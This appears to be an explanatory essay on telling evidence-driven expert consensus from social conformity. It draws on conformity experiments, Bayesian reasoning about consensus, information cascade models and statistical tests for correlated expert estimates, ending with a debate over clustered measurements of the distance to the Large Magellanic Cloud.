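# How to Tell Evidence-Driven Consensus from Social Conformity in Expert Communities

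## Why agreement alone does not show what caused it

An expert consensus is broad agreement among specialists in a field that some claim is true. Governments, courts and journalists rely on it because most people cannot check technical claims themselves. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, writes consensus statements for policymakers. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) recounts in *Experts* that American courts began asking in 1923 whether a scientific method was generally accepted before they let a witness testify from it.

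A consensus is evidence-driven if the evidence persuaded its members and their view would change if the evidence changed. Conformity means adopting or voicing a view because others hold it, to a greater extent than their opinions justify as evidence. A survey that counts how many experts agree can give the same number in both cases.

### Five causes of the same agreement

Suppose 100 toxicologists all accept that a food additive is harmless. One possible cause is that many teams ran their own studies, on different animals and with different methods, and all got the same result.

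Experts may also agree because they have common evidence, meaning data or arguments that many of them have seen. If 100 experts all read one large trial and found it convincing, they would agree without copying each other. Evidence still drives this agreement, but the agreement is more fragile because all 100 would be wrong if the trial's staff had mislabelled the doses.

Deference is adopting another person's conclusion without checking the reasons for it. Of 100 toxicologists who agree, perhaps five examined the data and the other 95 took their word for it. Deference can also happen in sequence, as in an information cascade, where people rationally ignore their own evidence and follow the choices others made before them.

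Under normative influence, people move toward others' views to gain approval or to avoid hurting their social standing or career. Some of the 100 may doubt that the additive is safe and call it harmless anyway, because doubters in their field lose grants.

Selective entry and exit can make a field unanimous without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 150 people trained in the field, and the 50 who doubted the additive's safety either found no post or left. Agreement would rise from 67 to 100 per cent. Ordinary training works partly this way. Goldman notes that authorities certify trainees who show, among other things, that they believe what the certifiers regard as the basic facts of the discipline. That filter may remove incompetence or dissent, and the final level of agreement would look the same either way.

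### Informational and normative influence

Two of these causes, deference and normative influence, work through other people's opinions, and psychologists learned to separate them in the 1950s. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the experiments that this work started from. Asch seated a college student among six to eight others who posed as subjects but worked for him. Everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a standard line in length, and on 12 of 18 rounds Asch's helpers all gave the same wrong answer. People who judge such lines alone err less than 1 per cent of the time, but Asch's 123 subjects went along with the wrong answer in 36.8 per cent of their choices, although about a quarter of them never did. In a variant where one other person answered truthfully, subjects made only a quarter as many errors.

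Asch's interviews with his subjects afterwards matter as much as the percentages, because they show that the subjects' answers were a poor guide to what they believed. Some who yielded had concluded that the group was right, while others yielded so as not to spoil the results. Some who held out had come to believe that the majority was correct, but still felt obliged to report what they saw.

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard named the two pressures normative and informational influence. Under informational influence, people move toward others' views because they take those views as evidence about the world. Deference is the extreme form of this. To separate the two influences, Deutsch and Gerard ran Asch's task with 101 students, each of whom faced 24 rounds in which the others answered wrongly.

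In an experiment by Deutsch and Gerard, students who were face to face with three of the experimenters' helpers made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction. Students behind partitions, who pressed buttons and saw lights that supposedly showed three other people's answers, made an average of 5.92. When Deutsch and Gerard kept the partitions but promised theatre tickets to the five groups with the fewest errors, the average rose to 12.47, even though the prize rewarded accuracy. Seven of the fifteen students in this condition mentioned, unprompted, an obligation to the others.

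Asch's control subjects, who judged alone, averaged well under one error, which suggests that most of the 5.92 errors behind the partitions occurred because students treated the lights as evidence. This comparison probably overstates how many errors had that cause, because many students had not grasped that nobody could identify their answers. Deutsch and Gerard explain the jump to 12.47 errors by group loyalty, but a prize for accuracy also gives a student reason to think that the others are trying hard, which makes their answers better evidence.

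In one variation, students behind the partitions first wrote down and signed their own answers, and errors fell to 1.38. The signed sheets recorded each student's independent impression, the view a person would hold if they gave no weight to other people's conclusions. Expert surveys seldom include such a record.

None of these figures applies to scientists, who have training, careers at stake and harder questions to answer than the length of a line. Conformity in such experiments has also declined somewhat in North America since the 1950s, according to the textbook chapter *Effects of Others' Examples and Opinions*. The distinction between the two influences still applies to scientists.

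### Relying on others is often reasonable

Being influenced by other people's judgments can be reasonable. Deutsch and Gerard were not surprised that people weigh the judgments of others, since everyone learns from birth that those judgments are often reliable. They compared it to changing one's mind about a line after a trusted measuring instrument gives a different reading. A toxicologist, for example, cannot repeat every study in her field. If her colleagues are usually right, she will be right more often by trusting them than by trying to work everything out herself.

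Following other experts can be a good policy for an individual expert and still make the group's agreement weaker evidence. Dellsén proves a version of this in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*. Suppose each member of one group of experts is exactly as likely to accept a claim as a counterpart in another group, and the two groups are equally likely to accept it unanimously if it is true. If the members of one group follow each other more, that group will accept the claim unanimously more often overall. The extra cases must all occur when the claim is false, because the groups are equally likely to agree when it is true. Agreement in the more independent group is therefore better evidence, even though its members are individually no better judges.

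Dellsén's solution is to separate what an expert believes from what she reports as an expert. A doctor giving a second opinion, for example, can report only what the symptoms and tests suggest to her, even if her own belief also takes the first doctor's diagnosis into account.

### What a consensus is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, makes the point exact. Write the probability of the claim as odds. Then:

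odds after learning of the consensus = odds before × P(consensus | claim true) ÷ P(consensus | claim false)

A consensus supports a claim only to the extent that the consensus would be more probable if the claim were true than if it were false. The ratio of these two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio.

Suppose an outsider gives the additive a 20 per cent probability of being harmless, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then hears that all 100 experts in the field agree that it is. In one possible field, laboratories work separately and dissenters face no penalty. All 100 experts there would agree on 60 per cent of true claims like this one and on 5 per cent of false ones. Agreement is then 12 times as likely if the claim is true, so the odds rise to 3 to 1 and the probability to 75 per cent. In another field, manufacturers fund the laboratories and doubters leave. The experts there would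 also agree on 60 per cent of true claims, but they would agree on 40 per cent of false ones. Agreement is then only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true, and the probability rises to only 27 per cent.

Goldman applies the same rule to each additional expert. If one toxicologist accepts 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones, her acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the outsider's probability that a claim is true from 20 to 50 per cent. If the other 99 repeat whatever she concludes, each would agree with her whether she was right or wrong, so each has a ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 50 per cent. An expert who follows her only 40 per cent of the time also adds nothing, provided that he is as likely to follow her when she is wrong as when she is right.

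A colleague who listens to her reasons and looks for flaws before agreeing does provide evidence that she is right. If he would endorse her conclusion 90 per cent of the time when it is right and 60 per cent of the time when it is wrong, his agreement raises the probability that she is right from 50 to 60 per cent. He doesn't need to be completely isolated from her, as long as he is more likely to disagree when she is wrong.

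Other philosophers disagree about how far this goes. Zach Barnett, like Goldman, argues in *Belief Dependence* that if an observer could have predicted with certainty that two or twenty thinkers would agree, their shared belief carries no more weight than one thinker's belief alone. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general. One reason for caution about the principle is that followers usually choose whom to follow. If 99 toxicologists picked this colleague after years of watching her work, their choice is some evidence that she is good.

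Perfect agreement can even weaken a case. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models a police line-up in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent of the time. It also assumes a 1 per cent chance that the police ran the line-up badly, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90 per cent of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95 per cent. Beyond a certain point, each further identification lowers that probability, because a bad line-up becomes the more likely explanation.

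Dellsén's *Consensus versus Unanimity* applies the idea to experts. In his example, an observer knows that a majority of 100 experts accept a theory, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that nearly all the rest adopted the majority view just because it was the majority view. Acceptance by 95 experts then supports the theory more than acceptance by all 100, which supports it about as much as acceptance by 86. This result assumes that independent experts each fail to accept a true theory 10 per cent of the time, so they would rarely all agree. Unanimity is suspicious only where some competent experts would be expected to err, so Dellsén exempts matters like the shape of the Earth, where the evidence leaves experts almost no room for error.

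### Miller's test: does knowledge best explain the agreement?

Nobody has a list of the false claims on which toxicologists have agreed, so the likelihoods for a real field are mostly guesswork. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), Boaz Miller offers a way to reason without them. He argues that a consensus is probably based on knowledge when shared knowledge explains it better than three alternatives. The first is that the experts are right by luck. The second, which he calls "epistemic misfortune", is that misleading evidence or a shared bias keeps them wrong, with little chance of correcting themselves. The third is that they agreed for reasons unrelated to truth. For example, in 1956 leading geneticists drafted a report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences that hid major disagreements among them about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise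 claim authority over the subject, and they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

Miller proposes three conditions which together make knowledge the best explanation. All three are matters of degree.

- Social calibration: the parties share standards of evidence, formal methods and basic assumptions about what exists, so that they really agree on the same thing. Toxicologists who have different doses in mind when they say "harmless" do not.
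- Apparent consilience of evidence: varied lines of evidence all seem to point the same way, and the group is not ignoring or suppressing contrary findings. Miller asks only for apparent consilience because scientists have several methods of combining evidence, and these can give different answers from the same data.
- Social diversity: the people who agree differ in funding, employer, background and outlook, so that no shared interest or blind spot accounts for their view.

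Miller does not think that a varied membership is enough by itself, because different biases can happen to favor the same conclusion. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, when a bacterium was the usual cause. Miller points to a prominent scientist's 1954 paper against the bacterial theory, to physiological theory that made bacteria in the stomach seem implausible, and to drug companies that profited from antacids. The philosopher Paul Thagard, however, holds that the bacterial theory was not a very coherent explanation until the 1980s, and that the researchers were wrong largely because of the evidence they had. Scholars still disagree about what caused the consensus, even though the cause of most ulcers has been known for decades.

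The most direct objection to the diversity condition comes from Jacob Stegenga, whose 2016 argument Miller sets out in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*. He argues that a consensus can be judged by how its members handled the evidence. They should include all the available evidence, assess it on several relevant criteria, and use methods strict enough to limit personal interpretation. Diversity may help with the first two, but in principle a community could meet both without it, and too much diversity makes strict assessment harder.

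Miller's answer is a thought experiment. Suppose that studies of several kinds all find that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer, and that no flaw is visible in any of them. Then it emerges that tobacco companies supported every one. The studies are the same as before, yet knowledge no longer looks like the best explanation. Real research gives the worry some substance. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. (Companies may also pick better drugs to study, so bias need not explain the whole gap.)

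Stegenga is right about a reader who can inspect everything, including unpublished trials, but few outsiders can. For them, facts about who funded the research and who left the field are evidence of how often such a field would agree on a false claim, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Diversity is best understood as a clue to that number. A lack of diversity does not refute a claim. As Miller stresses, it can be true and well supported even when agreement about it gives outsiders no additional reason to believe it.

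Miller's conditions have no measurement scale, and researchers have proposed more direct measures. The table shows what each cause would produce alone, though in real communities the causes mix. For example, a gap between anonymous and public answers identifies normative influence but does not distinguish the other four causes from each other. The textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* explains that informational influence normally changes what people privately believe. An anonymous survey can therefore miss deference entirely.

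| Cause | Experts' errors | Link between views and social ties | Anonymous and public answers | What changes the views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | Mostly unrelated | Weak | Same | New evidence, team by team |
| Common evidence | Alike | Weak, unless colleagues read the same work | Same | New evidence, for everyone at once |
| Deference | Alike, and matching the trusted source | Strong | Same | A change of mind by the trusted source |
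| Normative influence | Alike in public, less so in private | Strong in public | Different | A change in what dissent costs |
| Selective entry and exit | Alike among those who stay | Strong, even with no persuasion | Same among those who stay | New members more than changed minds |

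## How copying can produce agreement on a wrong answer

A field can agree on a falsehood even if every member reasons correctly, wants only the truth and has decent evidence. Two economic models from 1992 show how, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* presents the second model, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

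### A cascade, person by person

Suppose toxicologists judge a food additive one after another. The additive is harmless, but they all start out thinking it equally likely to be harmless or harmful. Each toxicologist runs one private test, which is right 70 per cent of the time, and then announces "harmless" or "harmful". The others hear the verdict but never see the test result. Anyone whose information is evenly balanced flips a coin.

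The first toxicologist announces whatever her test shows, so the second can infer her result from her verdict. If his own test agrees, he repeats her verdict. If it disagrees, the two tests cancel out and he flips a coin.

| First two verdicts | Probability | How it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Both "harmless" (right) | 59.5% | Both tests are right (49%), or only the first is right and the coin favors it (10.5%) |
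| One of each | 21% | The tests disagree and the coin favors the second |
| Both "harmful" (wrong) | 19.5% | Both tests are wrong (9%), or only the first is wrong and the coin favors it (10.5%) |

If the third toxicologist hears "harmless" twice, she will say "harmless" whatever her own test shows. She would hear two "harmless" verdicts 59.5 per cent of the time if the additive were harmless and 19.5 per cent of the time if it were harmful, so the odds that it is harmless rise to about 3.05 to 1. If her own test points to "harmful", she divides those odds by 70/30, or 2.33, which leaves about 1.3 to 1 in favor of "harmless". After two "harmful" verdicts, the same reasoning would make her say "harmful".

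The fourth toxicologist realises that the third would have given the same verdict regardless of her own evidence, so he learns nothing from it. He is in the same position she was in, so he also follows the earlier verdicts, as does everyone after him.

If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out and the third toxicologist decides as if she were the first. Each new pair has a 79 per cent chance of starting a cascade, so the chance that none has started after ten people is 0.04 per cent. The chance that a pair starts a cascade towards the wrong verdict is 19.5 per cent, so 24.7 per cent of cascades (19.5/79) are wrong.

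Each follower still gains from following, because followers are right 75.3 per cent of the time, while a toxicologist who trusted only her own test would be right 70 per cent of the time. But the group as a whole ignores nearly all its evidence. If 11 toxicologists showed each other their results and went with the majority, they would be wrong 7.8 per cent of the time. With 100, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000. More accurate tests make wrong cascades rarer, but even at 90 per cent accuracy, about 6 per cent of cascades are wrong.

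It also matters who speaks first. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the first speaker is even slightly more accurate than the rest, the second defers to her immediately, and so does everyone else. If the first toxicologist is right 71 per cent of the time and her colleagues 70 per cent, the field is right 71 per cent of the time, because its verdict rests on her test alone. If her accuracy falls to 69 per cent, the second toxicologist trusts his own test instead, later ones can draw on more than one test, and the field ends up right about 80 per cent of the time. It may therefore be better for the least accurate people to speak first, although Bikhchandani and colleagues find it hard to see how that order would come about by itself.

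### What people do in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They used two urns, one with two light balls and one dark, the other with two dark and one light. They picked an urn at random, and each participant privately drew a ball from it and put it back. The ball's color pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time. Participants then took turns guessing the urn aloud and earned money if they were right. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which earlier guesses gave someone good reason to ignore their own ball.

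People may have joined these cascades without reasoning as the model assumes. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory: Do they occur for the right reasons?*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained the data from their own experiment much better than Bayes' rule did.

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 experiments of this type. When people would have done better to follow others than to trust their own signal, they followed others only 44 per cent of the time. On average, they went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything above 1 to 1 should have been enough.

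That estimate was probably too harsh. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, repeated the analysis on a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. Weizsäcker had estimated how reliable the signals were from the ones participants happened to receive. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues instead used the true reliability, which participants had been told, and found that people made the better choice 60 per cent of the time and switched at odds of about 1.6 to 1. People earned 87 per cent of what the best choice would have paid when they should have followed others, and 93 per cent when they should have trusted themselves.

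Both analyses find that people favor their own evidence. They do slightly worse as a result, but they help whoever comes next, because acting on their own test reveals what it showed. Cascades among real people should therefore start later and break more easily than in the model, at least where nobody's job depends on the answer.

### Counting the same evidence many times

If people reason correctly, a cascade can make them wrong but seldom both wrong and very sure. A rational toxicologist who hears 100 identical verdicts knows that they may rest on only one or two tests, so she is no more than about 75 per cent confident before she runs her own test. Eyster and Rabin (2010) prove more generally in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* that if a claim is false, someone who starts from even odds and reasons correctly has at most a 1 in 99 chance of becoming 99 per cent sure of it.

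They think whole communities can be confidently wrong because people count the same evidence more than once. In their model, each person treats every earlier statement as if it reflected only that speaker's own evidence. Suppose the toxicologists announce exact probabilities instead of verdicts. The second correctly combines the first's evidence with his own. The third adds both earlier statements to her own result, so she counts the first toxicologist's evidence twice. The fourth counts it four times, the fifth eight times and the tenth 256 times.

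Rational listeners would eventually reach the truth in this setting, because each announcement reveals everything that its speaker knows. In Eyster and Rabin's simulations, naive listeners became certain of the wrong answer about 11 per cent of the time. (One of their proofs had a gap, which Sánchez Peña (2026) closed in an *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"* without changing the result.)

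How often people make this mistake depends on how the information reaches them. In Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, each participant received a private whole number, saw earlier participants' entries, and tried to state the sum of everyone's numbers so far. When people went one at a time, they only needed to add their own number to the last entry. Three-quarters did so, and participants earned 76 per cent of the maximum, compared with the 71 per cent they would have earned by ignoring each other.

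The results were much worse when participants went four at a time. Each of the four entries in the second round included all four numbers from the first, so anyone who added them up counted the first round four times. The correct method in the third round was to add the second-round entries and subtract three times the first-round total. Participants subtracted anything only about 35 per cent of the time in that round, and less often later. In most games the final entries were about ten times too extreme, and on average participants would have earned more by ignoring everyone else. Experts who publish every year after reading last year's papers face a problem more like this one, though they can ask each other where a conclusion came from.

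### Agreeing to protect a career

In the models so far, everyone wants the right answer. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) is instead about managers who want to look competent. It shows that a manager who cares about his reputation in the job market can rationally copy another's investment and ignore good information of his own.

A simple example shows why agreement can look like competence. Suppose half of toxicologists are able and would all reach the same conclusion, while the other half guess. An employer hears two toxicologists and assumes both are reporting honestly. If they disagree, at least one must be guessing, and the chance that the second is able falls from 50 to 33 per cent. If they agree, it rises to 60 per cent. The employer can work this out without knowing anything about the additive. The second toxicologist therefore has a reason to agree with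 the first even if his own test gave a different result.

This example assumes, as Scharfstein and Stein did, that able people tend to see the same thing. In a comment on Scharfstein and Stein's paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that the assumption is needed only in special cases, so the mechanism could apply more widely.

Reputational herding, a kind of normative influence, can reinforce a cascade. If an early majority forms honestly, later experts have reason both to believe it and to avoid being seen opposing it. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, ran a version of the urn experiment that rewarded people for conforming, and substantial cascades formed. Researchers use statistical tests to look for such herding among professional forecasters, whose predictions are dated and can be compared with outcomes.

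### Scientists who share their results

Scientists usually publish data along with their conclusions, which should protect them from cascades. James Weatherall and Cailin O'Connor tested how well this protection works in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2021). Their simulated scientists choose repeatedly between two options, such as an established treatment and a new one that may be better. They see their own results and those of connected colleagues, and update their beliefs correctly, but they also prefer to act as those colleagues do.

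Conformity generally made these communities less likely to reach an accurate consensus, and some split into lasting camps. A doctor who sticks with the old treatment to fit in collects no data on the new one, so she has none to share with her colleagues.

*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, April 2026) reports 2,301 simulations of scientific communities without social pressure. In each, between 20 and 200 artificial scientists run experiments on an invented world, build theories of it in the form of small neural networks, exchange data, and copy parts of each other's theories. Louis and Dubova varied how strongly the scientists preferred to copy from whoever's theory seemed most successful. The scientists can judge a theory only by how well it fits the data collected so far, but Louis and Dubova can also check it against the invented world.

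The scientists overrated their theories even when they copied nobody, and more so in more complex worlds. Copying apparently successful scientists widened the gap between apparent and actual success. It improved the worst quarter of theories (a correlation of 0.36) and damaged the best quarter (−0.57), with almost no effect on the average. It also made the predictions of scientists working on the same part of the world much more similar. When an algorithm searched for the habits that made theories look most successful, the communities it chose beat 81 per cent of randomly chosen ones on apparent success, but only 32 per cent on actual success.

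The simulated scientists have no information about fame or seniority. They converge because a theory fits the evidence, as an evidence-driven consensus is supposed to, yet they have partly stopped looking where the theory might fail. Following evidence and following each other are therefore harder to separate than the definitions suggest. It is hard to say how much this matters in real science, because the results depend on the invented world and every scientist in a given simulation copies in the same way. Louis and Dubova note that influence in the communities chosen by the algorithm was about as unequal as citations are in five real fields. This is weak support for applying the results to real science, since many other things make citations unequal.

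### Signs of a cascade, and why they are hard to see

The basic cascade model makes predictions that an outsider could in principle check. One is that the consensus depends on who spoke first. If 70 of 100 tests point to "harmless", pooling them gives "harmless" in any order. But in a cascade, the field may settle on "harmful" if the people with the other 30 results happen to speak early.

A field's history can't be rerun, so the closest substitute is to compare separate communities. Bikhchandani and colleagues point to tonsillectomy, which doctors performed on millions of children without controlled studies to support it. In 1938, some English regions had half the national rate and others had three times the national rate, and the only explanation found was differences in medical opinion. Separate cascades would produce this pattern, but so would each region having its own influential teacher,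 or doctors being penalized for departing from local custom. The order in which experts spoke is also hard to reconstruct. In the model everyone speaks once, whereas real experts talk before they publish and can change their minds afterwards. If they change their minds after hearing each other's reasons, the early speakers' advantage may disappear.

In a cascade, confidence should also stay flat as more people agree. The toxicologists' verdicts justify about 75 per cent confidence whether two people agree or 100, whereas pooling their tests would soon bring the group close to certainty. But confidence should also stay flat when experts share the same evidence, because 100 experts who have read the same trial have no more reason to be sure than two. Rising confidence doesn't rule out copying either, because naive followers grow more certain with every repetition. Experts who discuss their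 reasons may become more confident because they have heard new evidence or because they have heard the old evidence again, and researchers can't distinguish the two by surveying only how sure the experts are.

The most distinctive prediction is that a small public disclosure can break a cascade, however many people have joined. Suppose 1,000 toxicologists have said "harmless", and then a study of a kind that is right only 60 per cent of the time points to "harmful". The odds in favour of "harmless" fall from 3.05 to 1 to about 2 to 1. The next toxicologist's own test is now strong enough to decide her verdict, so she relies on it again. The field may return to "harmless" or switch, but private evidence again affects the outcome. If people agree because they fear punishment, by contrast, Bikhchandani and colleagues expect agreement to become sturdier as more people join.

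An observer can recognise such a collapse only by knowing that the disclosure was weak compared with the information the experts already had. In a New Mexico village, the share of maize growers planting a new hybrid rose from nothing in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947, then fell to 3 per cent two years later. Bikhchandani and colleagues offer this as a possible cascade that reversed. However, the growers gave up the hybrid because they decided it tasted worse, which they could have learned by eating it at home. A consensus can also survive new evidence without being sound, because naive followers and frightened ones can both stick to it despite that evidence.

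In research, regular publication may break wrong cascades before anyone notices them. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when private signals are right 75 per cent of the time, 81 per cent of cascades are correct. If an average of ten further signals become public for every 1,000 people, the figure rises to 98 per cent. Cascades are therefore more worrying where people pass on verdicts without the evidence behind them. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a paper that one journal rejects. If the referee at the next journal hears about the rejection, he has a reason to reject the paper too, and the third referee then has two reasons. Tracing published claims back to their sources can sometimes show whether people passed on evidence or only a verdict.

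Experts who all say the same thing may not be in a cascade, because some of them might still act on their own evidence if it were strong enough. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, could separate the two cases only by getting participants to reveal their beliefs as well as their choices. They also knew what evidence each participant had, because they had handed out the private signals themselves, and nobody has such a record for a working scientist.

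## Statistical signs that experts' estimates are not independent

Researchers rarely know what evidence each expert started with, but they can often see the estimates that experts publish, such as a safe dose, a distance or a company's profits next year. Statistical tests on these estimates can show that the experts' judgments are not independent, but they are less good at showing why.

### How many independent experts a panel is worth

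Suppose n toxicologists each estimate the highest safe daily dose of a food additive. Over many such questions, each toxicologist's errors average zero and have variance σ² (the average squared error). Let r be the correlation between any two toxicologists' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match.

An outsider averages the n estimates. The variance of the summed errors consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives:

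variance of the average's error = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

With unrelated errors, the average of m estimates would have variance σ² ÷ m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judgments, meaning how many fully independent judgments would carry as much information as the correlated ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), which shows that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

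With 100 toxicologists and r = 0.2, the effective number is 100 ÷ 20.8, or about 4.8. If one toxicologist is typically off by 10 milligrams, the average of 100 independent estimates would be off by about 1 milligram, but the average of these 100 is off by about 4.6. Recruiting more toxicologists hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r, which here is 5. Averaging cancels the part of the error that is unique to each expert but leaves the part they all share, which makes up a fraction r of the variance of each expert's error.

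| Experts | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 4.98 | 2.00 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

*How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) examines how much one more expert adds. If toxicologists' errors correlate at r = 0.2, the 101st toxicologist adds about 0.002 of an independent judgment. An equally accurate toxicologist whose errors were unrelated to everyone else's would add a whole one, more than all further recruits from the field combined, provided her estimate received more weight than one vote in 101.

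### Measuring the correlation

When the right answers eventually become known, r is easy to estimate. A researcher subtracts the right answer from each expert's estimate, correlates each pair of experts' errors across past questions, and averages the correlations over all pairs. This takes many questions, because with only 20, two experts whose errors have a true correlation of 0.2 could easily appear to have a correlation of 0 or 0.4.

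Nobody can calculate experts' errors without knowing the true answers. Correlating their estimates instead doesn't test whether the experts are independent, because two good experts will both give high estimates on some questions and low estimates on others simply by tracking the truth.

On a single question, researchers can see only how far apart the estimates are. An error that everyone shares moves all the estimates together, so it doesn't change their spread. The variance among the estimates is σ²(1 − r), where σ is the typical size of each expert's error and r is the correlation between experts' errors. Suppose 100 toxicologists' estimates of a safe dose have a standard deviation of 9 milligrams. Each toxicologist might typically be off by 9 milligrams, with unrelated errors, and the average would then be off by about 0.9 milligrams. The estimates would have the same spread if each toxicologist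 were typically off by 12.7 milligrams and r were 0.5, but the average would then be off by about 9 milligrams.

Another option is to ask people to judge how correlated the experts' errors are. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared several ways of eliciting judgments of correlation and found that experience with the variables and training in the method each helped somewhat, and that averaging answers from several methods could also help. But an outsider who guesses the correlation for a scientific field is guessing the very thing in dispute. She could instead estimate it from questions the field has already settled, though these may have been easier.

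### Shared evidence without influence

Even an accurate value of r would not show that experts had copied each other, because shared evidence also makes their errors alike. Shared evidence therefore undermines a well-known argument for trusting large groups, which rests on jury theorems. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, says these theorems concern the probability that a majority decision between two alternatives is correct. The classic one, by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, assumes that each voter is right more often than not and that the votes are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

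Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's independence assumption holds only if the truth is the latest common cause of all the votes. In courtrooms and many expert panels, the latest common cause is evidence that everyone has seen.

Suppose a trial points to the truth 90 per cent of the time, and each toxicologist independently has an 80 per cent chance of reading it correctly. Each is then right 74 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The majority of a large panel will nearly always read the trial correctly, so it will be right about 90 per cent of the time, and adding more members will not raise that figure. Applying Condorcet's theorem to the 74 per cent figure would wrongly suggest that a large panel is almost infallible, because the theorem assumes independent errors. Here the correlation between any two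 toxicologists' errors is about 0.17, even though none of them has heard from any other, because they all rely on the same trial.

Whether the toxicologists count as independent depends on what one holds fixed. Their votes are independent given the trial's result, but dependent given only whether the additive is harmless. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish four notions of independence and argue that the right one depends on the network of causes behind people's opinions, including any evidence they all see. An outsider who wants to find out whether the toxicologists copied each other should hold the trial's result fixed. She should not hold it fixed when deciding how far to trust them, because she doesn't know whether the trial was misleading. If she knows which studies each expert has read, she can try to count each study only once, a problem Clemen (1987)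 works on in *Combining Overlapping Information*.

### Measurements that agree too well

One test for independence works even when the true value is unknown. Scientists usually publish a measurement with an error bar, which shows how far off they expect it to be. If the error bars are accurate and the errors are independent, about 68 per cent of measurements should fall within one error bar of the true value and 38 per cent within half of one. If the measurements cluster much more tightly than that, either the error bars are too wide or something has pulled the measurements together.

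Schaefer (2007), in *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance*, ran this test on the distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy about 160,000 light years away that astronomers use to calibrate the distances to other galaxies. They express its distance on a logarithmic scale, where a difference of 0.1 is about 5 per cent. Before 2001, published values ranged from about 18.1 to 18.8, a much wider spread than the error bars suggested. In 2001, a heavily publicised Hubble Space Telescope project adopted a value of 18.50, give or take 0.10.

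Schaefer found 31 papers with new measurements after 2002. He expected about 12 to fall within half an error bar of 18.50, and 21 did. A test that compares the whole pattern of deviations with the expected one gave a probability of only 0.23 per cent for a mismatch this large. A more familiar test, which adds up the squared deviations, gave a much weaker result because three outlying papers contributed 14.0 of the 20.3 total. A few outliers can therefore keep this second test from detecting a cluster.

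Schaefer attributed the clustering to a bandwagon effect. An astronomer whose result is far from the accepted value can choose other reasonable inputs or delay the paper while looking for mistakes, and referees will examine it more harshly if she submits it. He noted that the clustering began within a year or so of the Hubble result. He also looked at the neighbouring Small Magellanic Cloud, whose distance astronomers measure in the same ways but which the Hubble project had not covered, and found that its published distances did not cluster. That comparison is clever but weak, because it includes only five measurements from 2003 onwards.

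de Grijs, Wicker and Bono (2014), in *Clustering of Local Group distances*, disagreed. They collected 233 distances to the Large Magellanic Cloud from 1990 to 2013 and traced which data lay behind them. Between 2001 and 2009, astronomers published 37 distances based on Cepheids (stars whose pulsation reveals their true brightness) and similar stars. Most of the papers that used ordinary Cepheids relied on a single catalogue, which a survey called OGLE II had released in 1999, and nearly all took their calibration from the same kinds of measurement within our own galaxy. Distances based on another type of star also came from overlapping samples. On this account the astronomers agreed because they had common evidence.

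De Grijs and colleagues also objected to the test, which assumes that the measurements are independent. Most of the error bars left out systematic errors, such as a mistake in a calibration that many teams use.

The two sides disagree about how much the papers had in common. Schaefer examined 13 Cepheid papers and judged that only two were not fully independent. The measurements were about twice as close together as their error bars implied. Correlated errors shrink the spread by a factor of √(1 − r), so shared errors alone could explain this only if r were about 0.75. The 31 papers would then be worth about 1.3 independent measurements under the effective-number formula.

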